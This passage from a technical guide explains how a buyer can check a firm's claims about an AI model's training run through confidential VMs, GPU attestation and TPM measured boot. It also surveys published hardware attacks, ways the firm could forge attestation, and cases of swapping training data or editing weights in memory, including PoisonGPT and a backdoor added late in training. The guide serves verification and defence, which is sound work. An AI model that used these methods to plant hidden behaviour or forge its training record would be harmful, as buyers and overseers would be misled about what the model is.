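For an ordinary rented VM, the provider runs the host and the virtual TPM, so the verifier only compares the two sets of boot measurements. The paper calls this a weaker guarantee because it depends on the provider running its systems honestly. The researchers built the design on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's processors, which have no runtime registers to compare.

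DCEA makes the cloud provider a trusted party. The provider must protect the server physically and certify only TPMs in its own buildings. *Proof of Cloud* argues that the provider would do so because it would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. This argument is plausible for a small customer's fine-tuning job, but less so for a cloud company that trains its own models, because the prover would then issue the certificates used to check its own claims.

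Forgery is also a risk when the prover and the provider are separate. The paper assumes that hardware signatures can't be forged, but the firm may have stolen a key from a server in its own office. It could use that key to forge a TDX quote that names the TPM key of a VM it rents from Google. The buyer should therefore require the TPM's signature to cover the run key too, so that the approved image in the rented VM must have generated that key.

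An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, has human witnesses confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. Its specification has two further levels, one based on DCEA and one with continuous monitoring, but neither was in operation when the forum post appeared. The alliance also had no public register for buyers to search, and visiting every processor is hard at scale.

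Here the buyer has to trust the witnesses. They can be independent even if the firm operates the hardware itself, but a visit shows only where the machine was that day, and the firm has access again as soon as they leave. The buyer should also ask who pays the witnesses, because Phala, which sells access to confidential machines, is among the companies behind the alliance.

### Endorsing the owner

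Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines its format. Every TDX platform has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. The endorsement contains the same identifier and the owner's name, preferably as an internet domain. A verifier compares the identifiers and, if they match, reports the owner's name to the buyer.

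This would make up for the lack of an operator signature on Google Cloud's TDX quotes. A forged quote signed with a key from the firm's office would carry the identifier of the firm's own server, which Google wouldn't have endorsed.

The scheme is at an early stage. Its definition is an Internet-Draft from July 2026 that expires in January 2027. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced a first version of the generator tool that only extracted identifiers. By July the tool could also build and sign endorsements, and Intel had released another tool for checking them. The buyer still needs an operator willing to sign. According to the forum post, neither OVH nor OpenMetal offered an endorsement of its own, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's processors.

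The owner, a cloud company, or a fleet manager signs the endorsements, rather than Intel, and Bronk and colleagues warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The format allows the signer and the owner to be different organizations, so the buyer has to check both names. Intel's verifier won't reject an endorsement based on who the owner is.

If the firm owns the server and signs the endorsement, every technical check can pass and the endorsement can be true. But the endorsement also shows that the firm had physical access to the machine, which is a reason to trust the quote less. Nor does an endorsement of ownership mean anyone inspected the hardware. The buyer's acceptance policy should name the operators she trusts and reject the firm as owner or signer.

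The draft also has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's generator gives each one a default lifetime of five years. If a cloud company sells a server to the firm after two years, the server's old endorsement could remain valid for three more. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and an SGX factory reset whenever a machine changes hands. The reset gives the platform a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches.

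### Approved processors, inspections and seals

A list of approved processors is stricter than an endorsement. The buyer, or somebody she trusts, records the identifiers of processors that are in secure locations and rejects quotes from any others. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists. For a training claim, the list should also record which GPUs are in each server, so that the buyer can detect a report taken from another computer.

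She has to trust whoever keeps the list. If the firm supplies it, or if a listed server is in the firm's building, the list provides no protection against an interposer, because the forged evidence would come from an approved processor and an approved GPU.

A processor can also arrive at a secure site with its key already stolen. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* that an attacker could take the key from a second-hand processor months or years before installation and use it later. He asks whether a physical audit, followed by locking and sealing the server, would solve this. It could help if the operator first did a factory reset, which would give the processor a new identifier. Quotes signed with the stolen key would still carry the old identifier, and whoever keeps the list of approved identifiers would approve only the new one.

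The best option for a firm that insists on using its own server is to have an independent inspector open the machine, check every memory slot, watch the factory reset, record the new identifier and seal the case. The seals must stay intact until the run is over and an outside party has timestamped the evidence.

The buyer now has to trust the inspector and the seals. This can work even when the prover and the operator are the same company, as long as the inspector doesn't answer to that company. But the company keeps the machine between visits, and DDRop's interposer takes only minutes to install. Without reliable seals, or cameras that the inspector controls, one unsupervised hour would be enough for any of the three attacks. The inspector can't rely on slow memory as a warning sign either, since DDRop runs at normal speed.

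Inspecting a large cluster is expensive. Intel requires at least eight memory modules per server for TDX, so a 128-server cluster has at least 1,024. The inspector has to check all of them, because a single dishonest node can control the averaged gradient. When a server fails during the run, the inspector has to come back and check its replacement before it can join.

Chips that resist tampering would reduce the need for inspectors. AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but confidential VMs run on its EPYC processors. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that regenerates its signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The forum post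 describes that part of the project as a four-year programme.

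## What must be believed about Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

The buyer of the 8-billion-parameter model depends on companies she can't inspect, even if an inspector stands beside the server. She has to believe that Intel or AMD designed a secure processor, that nobody copied its keys at the factory, and that its firmware works as documented. She has to believe the same about NVIDIA's GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) compares protected hardware with purely cryptographic methods. The hardware is faster and easier to deploy, but its security depends on trusting the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

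### Who leaves the list and who joins it

Suppose the firm rents its server. This table compares an ordinary signed description of the training run with an attested one.

| Party | Ordinary description | Attested statement |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's staff with access to the training machine | Trusted | Off the list, if the measured image blocks logins |
| The holder of the firm's release key | Trusted | Off the list, because the run key signs instead |
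| The cloud company's administrators, hypervisor and BIOS | Trusted | Off the list, unless the processor has a flaw |
| People who can open the server | Trusted | Trusted |
| Whoever wrote and reviewed the training code | Trusted | Trusted, but the buyer can have the same code reviewed |
| Whoever vouches for the dataset's contents | Trusted | Trusted |
| Designers of the processor, the GPU and their firmware | Trusted to make chips that compute correctly | Also trusted to make chips that resist their own administrator |
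| Whoever installs and certifies the chips' keys | Not needed | Trusted |
| Whoever publishes reference values and revokes bad firmware | Not needed | Trusted |
| The operator of a hosted verifier | Not needed | Trusted, if the buyer uses one |

On Azure, Microsoft stays on the list as well, because its paravisor runs inside the VM.

Not having to trust the hypervisor is a gain. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside a rented VM. An intruder with that access could copy another customer's data and weights, but should get only encrypted bytes if that customer uses a confidential VM.

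### What a chip maker could forge

Intel could forge a quote without breaking into a processor. It could generate a key on any computer, certify it as the key of a fully patched platform, and use it to sign any measurements and report data. The buyer's software would trace the signature to the same root certificate as a genuine one. A thief with Intel's certificate-signing keys could do this too, and a government might order Intel to do it. A quote contains no evidence about how Intel stores those keys or who can use them.

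AMD almost certainly holds a secret for every chip. Its service can certify a chip's key for any firmware version without contacting the chip, and AMD is very unlikely to have stored a public key in advance for every combination of versions on every chip. It must therefore calculate the public key on request from a secret that would also let it calculate the private key. Anyone who copied a chip's secret could sign reports as the server containing that chip, even if an inspector had approved that server.

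If someone at NVIDIA's factory kept a copy of a GPU's permanent identity key, they could certify false GPU reports until NVIDIA revoked the GPU's certificate. NVIDIA could also sign a reference manifest for altered firmware. A GPU with that firmware would pass every check and could return weights the prover had chosen.

The buyer needs signatures from both Intel and NVIDIA, but the firm could fake the attestation with help from either one. With Intel's help, it could forge the quote and add a real report from an idle GPU. With NVIDIA's help, it could boot the approved image and attach a GPU with malicious firmware.

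A chip maker also decides what counts as a flaw. SNPeek is a toolkit for measuring how much a confidential VM leaks through side channels, such as patterns of memory use that the host can observe. In its response, also titled *SNPeek*, AMD classed every technique in the researchers' paper as known and outside its threat model. It pointed to two Zen 5 features that reduce the leakage and advised developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. The advice is sensible, but a buyer shouldn't expect new firmware for a problem that AMD has put outside its threat model.

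How much this matters depends on who the buyer is. Intel has no obvious reason to help a small firm lie about 52,000 training records. A foreign government checking an American laboratory's claim has more reason to worry, because all three chip makers are American and the US government could pressure both them and the laboratory.

### Why a processor flaw undoes a claim about GPU work

Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential VM holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives any of it, and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the VM undermines the integrity of the GPU's work. Wang and Oswald found that most research designs for protected GPUs also depend on the CPU, because they shield the GPU's driver in a protected environment there.

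Suppose an attacker can write to the memory of the firm's VM. The training program copies a batch of licensed records into memory and hashes it, and the attacker then replaces the batch with pages from pirated books. The driver encrypts the pages and sends them to a genuine H100, which trains on them. The GPU's report is still valid, because its firmware and mode are unchanged, and the dataset hash still matches the licensed records. The attacker could also wait until the run ends and overwrite the finished weights just before the program hashes them.

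### AMD's internal routing

In 2026 researchers published several attacks of this kind that need no memory interposer. Most exploit the Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between an AMD processor's cores, memory controllers and security processor.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that an ordinary server relies on the BIOS and the hypervisor to set up this network correctly. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but they can still change parts of the configuration. The security processor has no guarantee that its reads and writes go where it sent them. If an attacker misdirects them, start-up can finish normally and leave the VMs' memory unprotected.

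Fabricked was the first published attack in this family. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports that the attack gives an attacker arbitrary access to a VM's memory and lets them forge attestation reports. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes a second, BreakFAST. *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that makes the security processor work from out-of-date memory, which lets a malicious hypervisor read and write inside a fully attested VM.

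Mior, the newest attack, is the most serious for a training claim. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a team at ETH Zurich read and changed a confidential VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team also made a malicious VM's attestation report contain a harmless VM's measurement. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. The team tested only one chip, an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5), and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected.

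To use Mior, an attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card. A customer who rents a VM lacks the first two, but a firm with its own GPU server has all three. Mior would let that firm boot an altered training image and present the approved measurement without attaching anything to the memory slots.

AMD's bulletin on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), lists a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version for each processor series. A buyer can check for the fix by comparing this minimum with the version in the attestation report. The minimum is 28 for EPYC 8004 and 9004 processors and 5 for the 9005 series. The 7003 series needs version 29 and a mitigation bit. The bulletin's summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its table includes older series, so she should go by the table.

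AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, which appears to describe Staleus, doesn't give a minimum version to check for in an attestation report. AMD fixed this flaw and Fabricked in the same firmware packages for the 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, so the minimum version for Fabricked is a reasonable substitute on those machines.

The buyer should also ignore severity scores. If she followed only high-severity bulletins, she would miss these two flaws, either of which an attacker could use to falsify a training run. AMD rated them 5.9 and 4.0 out of 10 and counted no loss of confidentiality in either score, although the researchers report that an attacker can read a VM's memory.

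### SKYFALL and other flaws

*SKYFALL* exploits data left in the processor's cache. Privileged software on the host can use the attack to recover a confidential VM's state, decrypted microcode (the processor's internal firmware) and memory reserved for System Management Mode, in which firmware runs with more privilege than the operating system. According to The Hacker News, the researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, also recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM. They had changed the VM's kernel to make this easier, but they say a real attacker would not need the change.

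SKYFALL reads data without altering it, so it can't swap the training records. But the run key passes through the processor's registers when the program signs a statement, and an attacker who captured the key could sign a false statement about a different checkpoint. A fresh quote for the released checkpoint guards against this, because the researchers don't report forging quotes.

StackWarp attacks the program running in the VM. A malicious host can manipulate the VM's stack pointer, which tracks where a program stores its working data, and so run its own code inside the VM, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. CISPA, the German research centre where Zhang and colleagues found the flaw, lists program manipulation among the risks.

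| Attack | What it allows | Affected AMD processors | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Running code inside a confidential VM | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode patch |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Reading and changing memory; forging reports | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus, June 2026 | Reading and changing memory | EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
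| Mior, November 2026 | Reading and changing memory; forging reports | EPYC 9135 tested; Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| SKYFALL, November 2026 | Reading a VM's state and other protected data | Tested on EPYC processors | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The dates for Fabricked and Staleus are the dates of AMD's bulletins. AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, who must then issue their own BIOS updates, so a server from a slow manufacturer could remain exposed to Mior well into 2027.

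Two other flaws involve powers that normally belong to AMD. Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161* describes a faulty signature check that let a server's administrator load malicious microcode and break a confidential VM's protection. AMD signs the genuine microcode, so it could have loaded such code without this flaw. AMD (2026) announced in May that missing locks on some registers might let an administrator run code in the security processor. That processor signs the attestation reports, so such code could probably forge them.

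Intel has had serious flaws too, including those in the TDX module that it disclosed in February. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in November. According to OffSeq's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), there are three, all in the program that moves confidential VMs between servers, and Intel has released patches. A firm can avoid that program by choosing a provider that doesn't migrate its VMs. AMD's list may be longer partly because of where people looked, since researchers at ETH Zurich worked on four of the five attacks in the table.

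### What outsiders could inspect in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had fairly good access to the software in the VM. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so they could add logging and follow each request to the GPU. The CUDA runtime, which programs use to run work on the GPU, is closed-source, but they could observe it indirectly by loading modified libraries around it. They could also extract attestation reports and certificates, and measure what share of the control registers the GPU's firewall blocked.

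The researchers couldn't observe the GPU's firmware running. Most of it is closed and runs on processors inside the GPU, so they had to infer what each processor does. Their server had eight H100s but didn't support a confidential VM with more than one, and they could discuss multi-GPU training and direct device access only in theory. They also left out attacks that open the chip package to probe its memory.

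This gives the buyer an independent account of the traffic between a VM and a single H100. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA. She learns much less from this account about whether the firmware would resist attack by a determined prover, or about the encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs. If outsiders have published few flaws in that firmware, that is weak evidence that few exist.

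AMD's firmware is easier to study. Slides from the security conference Black Hat (2025) quote the source code of AMD's SEV firmware while explaining an earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), which worked on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. Readable source code didn't prevent the flaw, though it probably made it easier to find and explain.

### How much harder forgery becomes

Attestation makes it harder for the firm to lie about its training data. Without it, the firm could just write a false description. To cheat despite attestation, the firm would need either control of the server's firmware and a flaw that the buyer's acceptance policy doesn't exclude, or help from inside a chip maker. Few small firms could find such a flaw themselves, and a chip maker that helped one customer cheat would risk its whole business in confidential computing.

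The flaws also came to light because independent researchers looked for them, and those researchers told the manufacturer first. AMD had released its main fixes for Fabricked by mid-December 2025, four months before it published the bulletin. A firm that read about the attack in April and tried it on an unpatched machine would have produced a report with an old version number, which a careful buyer would reject. The safety margin is smaller for Mior, because its details came out before the platform firmware was due.

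A patch can't undo what people who knew of the flaw earlier may have already done with it. Researchers published a new way to break SEV-SNP every few months in 2026, so a buyer should assume that somebody knows of one that isn't public yet. Attestation with that risk is tolerable in a licensing dispute over a small model, but it is a poor basis for a claim that a government would spend heavily to falsify.

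### Ways to rely on the chip makers less

A second signer reduces the risk of forgery only if it vouches for the same fact as the first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the firm can forge Intel's evidence and an independent 5% chance that it can forge NVIDIA's. The claim depends on both, so the chance that at least one fails is 9.75%. If Intel and a cloud operator both sign the VM's measurements and the run key, the firm has to defeat both. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. On a rented machine with a virtual TPM, the operator's signature costs almost nothing.

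The firm could instead repeat the run on an AMD machine, but this doubles the cost and still depends on NVIDIA. The risks also overlap more than assumed in the arithmetic, since the same interposer attacks work on both Intel's and AMD's processors.

**Open-source roots of trust.** A root of trust is the part of a chip that checks its firmware and protects its identity key. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust. It adds nothing to the cost of a training run, but the firm needs chips that contain it. Reviewers can read the hardware design as well as the code, but they can't inspect a finished chip to confirm that the factory followed the design. The manufacturer also still decides which keys to certify. An open security processor might not have prevented Mior, because the weakness was in the routing around the processor.

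**Re-running sampled steps.** The buyer can repeat parts of the training herself without relying on any attestation key, just as she can when the firm owns the server. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the firm's 9,750-step run has 98 stretches. Repeating 20 of them takes about a fifth of the original GPU time, and the firm has to keep about 11 TB of resumable checkpoints. If the firm used the wrong data in ten stretches, the buyer has a 91% chance of catching it. She must choose the stretches after the firm has published the hashes of all the checkpoints, so that it can't prepare only the ones she will test.

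Spot checks work less well against a small change. At 16 records per step, 200 poisoned records fit into 13 steps, and a random sample of 20 stretches has only a one in five chance of including the stretch that contains them. The buyer should always repeat the last stretch, because no later training could weaken a backdoor that the firm added there. She also needs the training records, which the firm may not be allowed to share. Liu and Sharma's chained training records would support these spot checks.

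**Zero-knowledge proofs of training** let the firm prove that a committed dataset and training procedure produced the checkpoint, without revealing the data or the weights. The buyer needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) produced a 1.63 MB proof that took 130 milliseconds to check, but proving took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters and a batch size of 16. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each step of the firm's model would take more than eight days to prove, and the whole run about 220 years. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to prove the run in a month.

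## When only a TPM is available

The firm with the 8-billion-parameter model may not have confidential hardware. Its eight GPUs might be A100s, which have no confidential mode, and the confidential VMs on Azure and Google Cloud come with only one GPU each. But most servers contain a TPM, as *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out, and cloud companies supply virtual ones. The TPM can sign a record of how the machine started and which hashes the training program reported. The record is much weaker evidence than a confidential VM and GPU provide, but it costs almost nothing to produce.

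### Measured boot

In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before running it. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe the procedure:

1. The first code to run hashes itself and sends the hash to the TPM. Nothing ran earlier that could check this code, so the verifier has to trust it.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, extends one of the TPM's registers (PCRs) with the hash, and only then runs the boot loader.
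3. The boot loader does the same for the kernel and its startup files.
4. The system keeps an event log that explains each hash. The log stays outside the TPM, which has little memory.
5. The verifier sends a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with its attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature, compares the log's hashes with those of known software, and replays the log to see whether it produces the signed values.

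The firmware records the boot loader's hash before the boot loader runs, so even a malicious boot loader that takes over the machine can't remove its hash from the record.

The record includes only what the software adds to it. If the boot loader runs a driver without hashing it, the log and the signed registers still agree, so the verifier can't detect the omission. The log may also be split across several files. Lacko and Švenda captured the TPM traffic of Linux systems that use systemd, the startup software in most major distributions. They found that the platform's event log was missing some later measurements, which systemd and the kernel had written to two other files. A buyer who receives only the platform's log can't explain the register values that include those measurements.

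Documentation isn't always a reliable source for the expected register values. One systemd component extended register 8 for about five years before the manual mentioned this. The firm should therefore boot its exact image several times and record the values.

### Adding the training job's hashes

A TPM has 24 registers. The industry group that writes the TPM standard reserves registers 0 to 7 for the platform and 8 to 15 for the operating system and its services. The training program can extend one register in the 8 to 15 range with the hashes of its configuration, base model and dataset, and another in that range with the hash of the finished checkpoint's manifest. The buyer recalculates both values from the published hashes, as she would for a TDX runtime register.

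The firm should pick registers that are still zero after boot. On a standard Fedora or Ubuntu system, the boot software uses registers 8 and 14, and the kernel uses 10. Registers 16 and 23 are unsuitable because software can reset them without a reboot. A single quote should cover both the boot registers and the job's registers, because otherwise the firm could combine an untampered machine's boot record with another machine's training hashes.

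Besides register values, Amazon's signed attestation document has optional fields for a nonce, a public key and the user's own data, according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*. The program could use these fields to include the run key and the hash of a training statement. The document also contains the time of signing, which Intel's quotes and AMD's reports lack.

### AICert

Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), developed with support from the Future of Life Institute, is a working example of this method for fine-tuning. By default, it runs on an ordinary Azure VM with an A100.

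Mithril Security supplies a fixed disk image containing the operating system, the AICert server and Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning tool. The customer's configuration file names a base model and a dataset, each pinned to a specific version. According to Mithril's *AICert tech overview*, after the VM boots, the server records its own certificate, records the inputs, runs the fine-tuning job, records the outputs and requests a quote.

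| Register | Contents | How the user checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Firmware | Software compares it with a known value |
| 4 | Kernel, startup files and boot stub, in one file | Software compares it with a known value |
| 12 and 13 | Kernel command line and system extensions | Must be zero, because AICert allows neither |
| 14 | Hashes of the inputs | By hand |
| 8 | Hashes of the outputs | By hand |
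| 15 | Hash of the server's certificate | By hand |

The image's firewall rules block nearly all network traffic, and the fine-tuning container has no outside connection. Changing the host's rules would change register 4.

To check a proof file, the user runs `aicert verify`, which compares the registers with the image's expected values. AICert can't include expected hashes for other people's datasets in advance, so Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to compare the dataset hashes themselves. The buyer of the firm's model would get the hashes of the base model and dataset from their publishers and calculate the checkpoint's hash from the files she received. She should also confirm that the listed hashes produce the signed values of registers 14 and 8.

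Two entries need extra care. The proof file's figure for computing power is whatever the training software reported. The sample configuration pins its inputs with SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers produced a collision in 2017. A firm that prepares its own dataset could exploit this weakness, so the buyer should ask for SHA-256 hashes as well.

AICert appears to be abandoned. Its code was last changed on 25 June 2024, a month before Aguirre and Millet announced the project, according to a June 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. The repository was not marked as archived, but it had no tagged releases, even though the announcement called it version 1.0. Mithril Security moved on to software for web agents, and another French start-up, H, then bought the company, according to The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025). Aguirre and Millet had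 planned to add support for Azure's confidential GPUs next, but there is no sign that Mithril did so. They also acknowledged that no third party had audited AICert, and Mithril's *Welcome to AICert!* still warns against production use. The firm can borrow the design, but it would have to maintain the code itself.

### What a confidential VM and GPU would add

Suppose the firm rents an ordinary VM with eight A100s and records its run in this way. Compared with a run in a confidential VM with confidential GPUs, the buyer gets the following:

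| | TPM record from an ordinary VM | Confidential VM and GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Software loaded at boot | Hashes signed by the cloud's virtual TPM | Measurements signed with a key that chains to the chip maker |
| Dataset and checkpoint | Hashes that the training program reported | Hashes that the training program reported |
| Memory during the run | The host can read and change it | The processor isolates it from the host |
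| GPUs | Normally no evidence | A signed report from each GPU |

The second row is the same in both columns because the buyer relies on the measured program in both cases. But anyone who controls the host of an ordinary VM can swap the training records or overwrite the weights in memory, while doing so on a confidential VM requires a processor flaw or a physical attack. AICert's registers also don't cover the GPU's firmware.

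A virtual TPM also requires the buyer to trust the cloud provider. The provider runs the TPM as software and certifies its key, so it could sign any register values. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda put a relay between a VM and its software TPM and captured every command from outside the VM, with no significant effect on boot time. They only recorded the traffic, but a relay in that position could also change it.

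*Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) makes the same criticism of Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's virtual TPMs, whose security the providers guarantee. Mithril's own documentation correctly lists the cloud provider as trusted, although Aguirre and Millet write that hardware features make it possible to certify training without a trusted third party.

The buyer may learn very little from the firmware registers. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that registers 0 and 1 have constant values so that Amazon can update its early boot code without disturbing customers. In AICert's sample measurements, registers 1, 2 and 3 all have the same value, probably because the firmware recorded only a standard end marker in them.

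A virtual TPM can be stronger if it runs where the host can't reach it, as on Azure's confidential VMs. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes one that runs inside an AMD confidential VM, isolated from both the host and the guest operating system. But a firm with an AMD processor that supports confidential VMs already has better evidence than an ordinary TPM can give.

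### Hashing files while the system runs

Measured boot normally stops once the system is up. Linux can continue the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which logs the hash of each program and library it loads and extends register 10 with each log entry. The first entry is a hash of the boot registers, which ties the later entries to how the machine booted.

This helps detect changes during a long run. If someone installs a modified PyTorch library on the third day and restarts the training program, the new hash appears in the log, whereas a confidential VM's launch measurement would stay the same. With a broader policy, IMA also hashes every file that the administrator account reads, which can include the training script and the dataset.

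To catch a change early, someone has to read the log during the run. The 2019 paper *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* tested this with Keylime, a tool that collects the log together with regular TPM quotes. Keylime detected an unapproved script in under a second, and hashing added no noticeable delay even to a job that opened a great many files. The buyer, or an auditor she trusts, could run a verifier like Keylime during the firm's training job.

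However, IMA can miss tampering. According to the Linux-IMA Wiki, it rehashes a changed file only if the filesystem keeps a version counter for each file. IMA is part of the kernel, and *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that an attacker who controls the kernel can undermine IMA and its extensions. It also hashes only files, so it can't detect changes to the weights in memory, where they stay for the whole run.

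### Changing the weights in memory

*TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) tests this last weakness on an anti-cheat system for Linux games that combines IMA's log with a TPM quote containing a fresh nonce. The paper reports six attacks on a demonstration game. The system blocked all four that involved altered files, old evidence or a fake TPM. The other two changed the game's memory while it was running, and both succeeded without leaving anything in the record.

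An engineer with administrator rights on the firm's VM could do the same to a model. Suppose the approved program trains the model on the approved records for all 9,750 steps. Just before the program hashes the checkpoint, the engineer changes some weights in memory. The program then hashes the altered weights and extends register 8. The boot registers are still correct, IMA's log still contains only approved files, and the buyer's copy of the checkpoint matches the record.

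The change can be small. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet describes PoisonGPT, an earlier demonstration in which Mithril edited an open model with about 6 billion parameters so that it spread misinformation. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the edit. The buyer might catch the engineer by rerunning the last stretch of training, but the TPM's record would give her no reason to do so.

On a confidential VM, blocking administrator logins prevents most of this, because the processor keeps the host out of the VM. On an ordinary VM, blocking logins stops the firm's engineer but not the cloud provider's staff or an intruder who has taken over the host. The image should also disable hibernation, which can write the machine's memory to a disk the firm controls.

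### When a TPM record is enough

A TPM record is reasonable evidence if the firm rents the machine from a cloud provider with no stake in the claim, and the image blocks the firm's own access. The buyer must still trust the provider's administrators and hypervisor, as well as its physical security, which she would have to trust even with a confidential VM. That risk may be acceptable for a licensing question about a small model.

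The record also suits firms that have tight budgets or whose GPUs have no confidential mode. It avoids the slowdown from confidential mode. A quote took about two seconds on Gedela and Yaswanth's desktop computer. The firm could also keep its original eight-GPU job if the cloud offers a virtual TPM on that type of machine.

If the buyer trusts a third party this much, she could instead ask it to run the training and sign the result. The platform in *AIBoMGen* is meant to be such a neutral party. This arrangement may be simpler for the buyer, but the firm has to find a platform that both sides trust and that can run its job. A cloud provider's virtual TPM signs whatever the VM measures, and the provider doesn't need to know anything about the model.

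The evidence is much weaker if the cloud provider has invested in the firm or trains competing models, and weaker still if the firm owns the server. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks in which someone resets a separate TPM chip while the computer keeps running, then sends it the hashes of approved software. They also cite attacks on TPMs built into the processor's firmware. The owner may not need these attacks, since a device plugged into the server may be able to change its unencrypted memory.

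### Wording the weaker claim

Mithril's material shows how easily a TPM record can sound stronger than it is. It promises "irrefutable proof of model provenance" and describes the ordinary Azure VM's software as an enclave. It also suggests that a company could prove its model wasn't trained on copyrighted data. The firm should replace such phrases with narrower ones:

| Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|
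| "The hardware proves that this dataset produced the model." | "The measured program reported this dataset's hash and this checkpoint's hash." |
| "We trained the model in a secure enclave." | "We trained the model in an ordinary cloud VM with measured boot." |
| "Nobody can forge this certificate." | "The cloud provider could forge this record." |
| "The model contains no copyrighted text." | "The program reported reading only the listed dataset. Its contents need a separate review." |

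A complete statement from the firm might read:

> On 10 January 2026, a virtual machine at ExampleCloud booted the image with the measurements listed below. The training program in that image reported the hashes listed below for its configuration, base model, dataset and finished checkpoint. ExampleCloud's virtual TPM signed these values. We are relying on ExampleCloud to have protected the machine's memory, GPUs and virtual TPM. We have no attestation from the makers of the processor or the GPUs.

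The machine-readable record should state the same limits. In a SLSA record, `builder.id` stands for everything the buyer must trust, so the page it links to should name ExampleCloud as well as the disk image. The firm should also give these runs a different `buildType` from its confidential runs. Otherwise, a buyer's software could accept a TPM-only record under a policy written for confidential runs.
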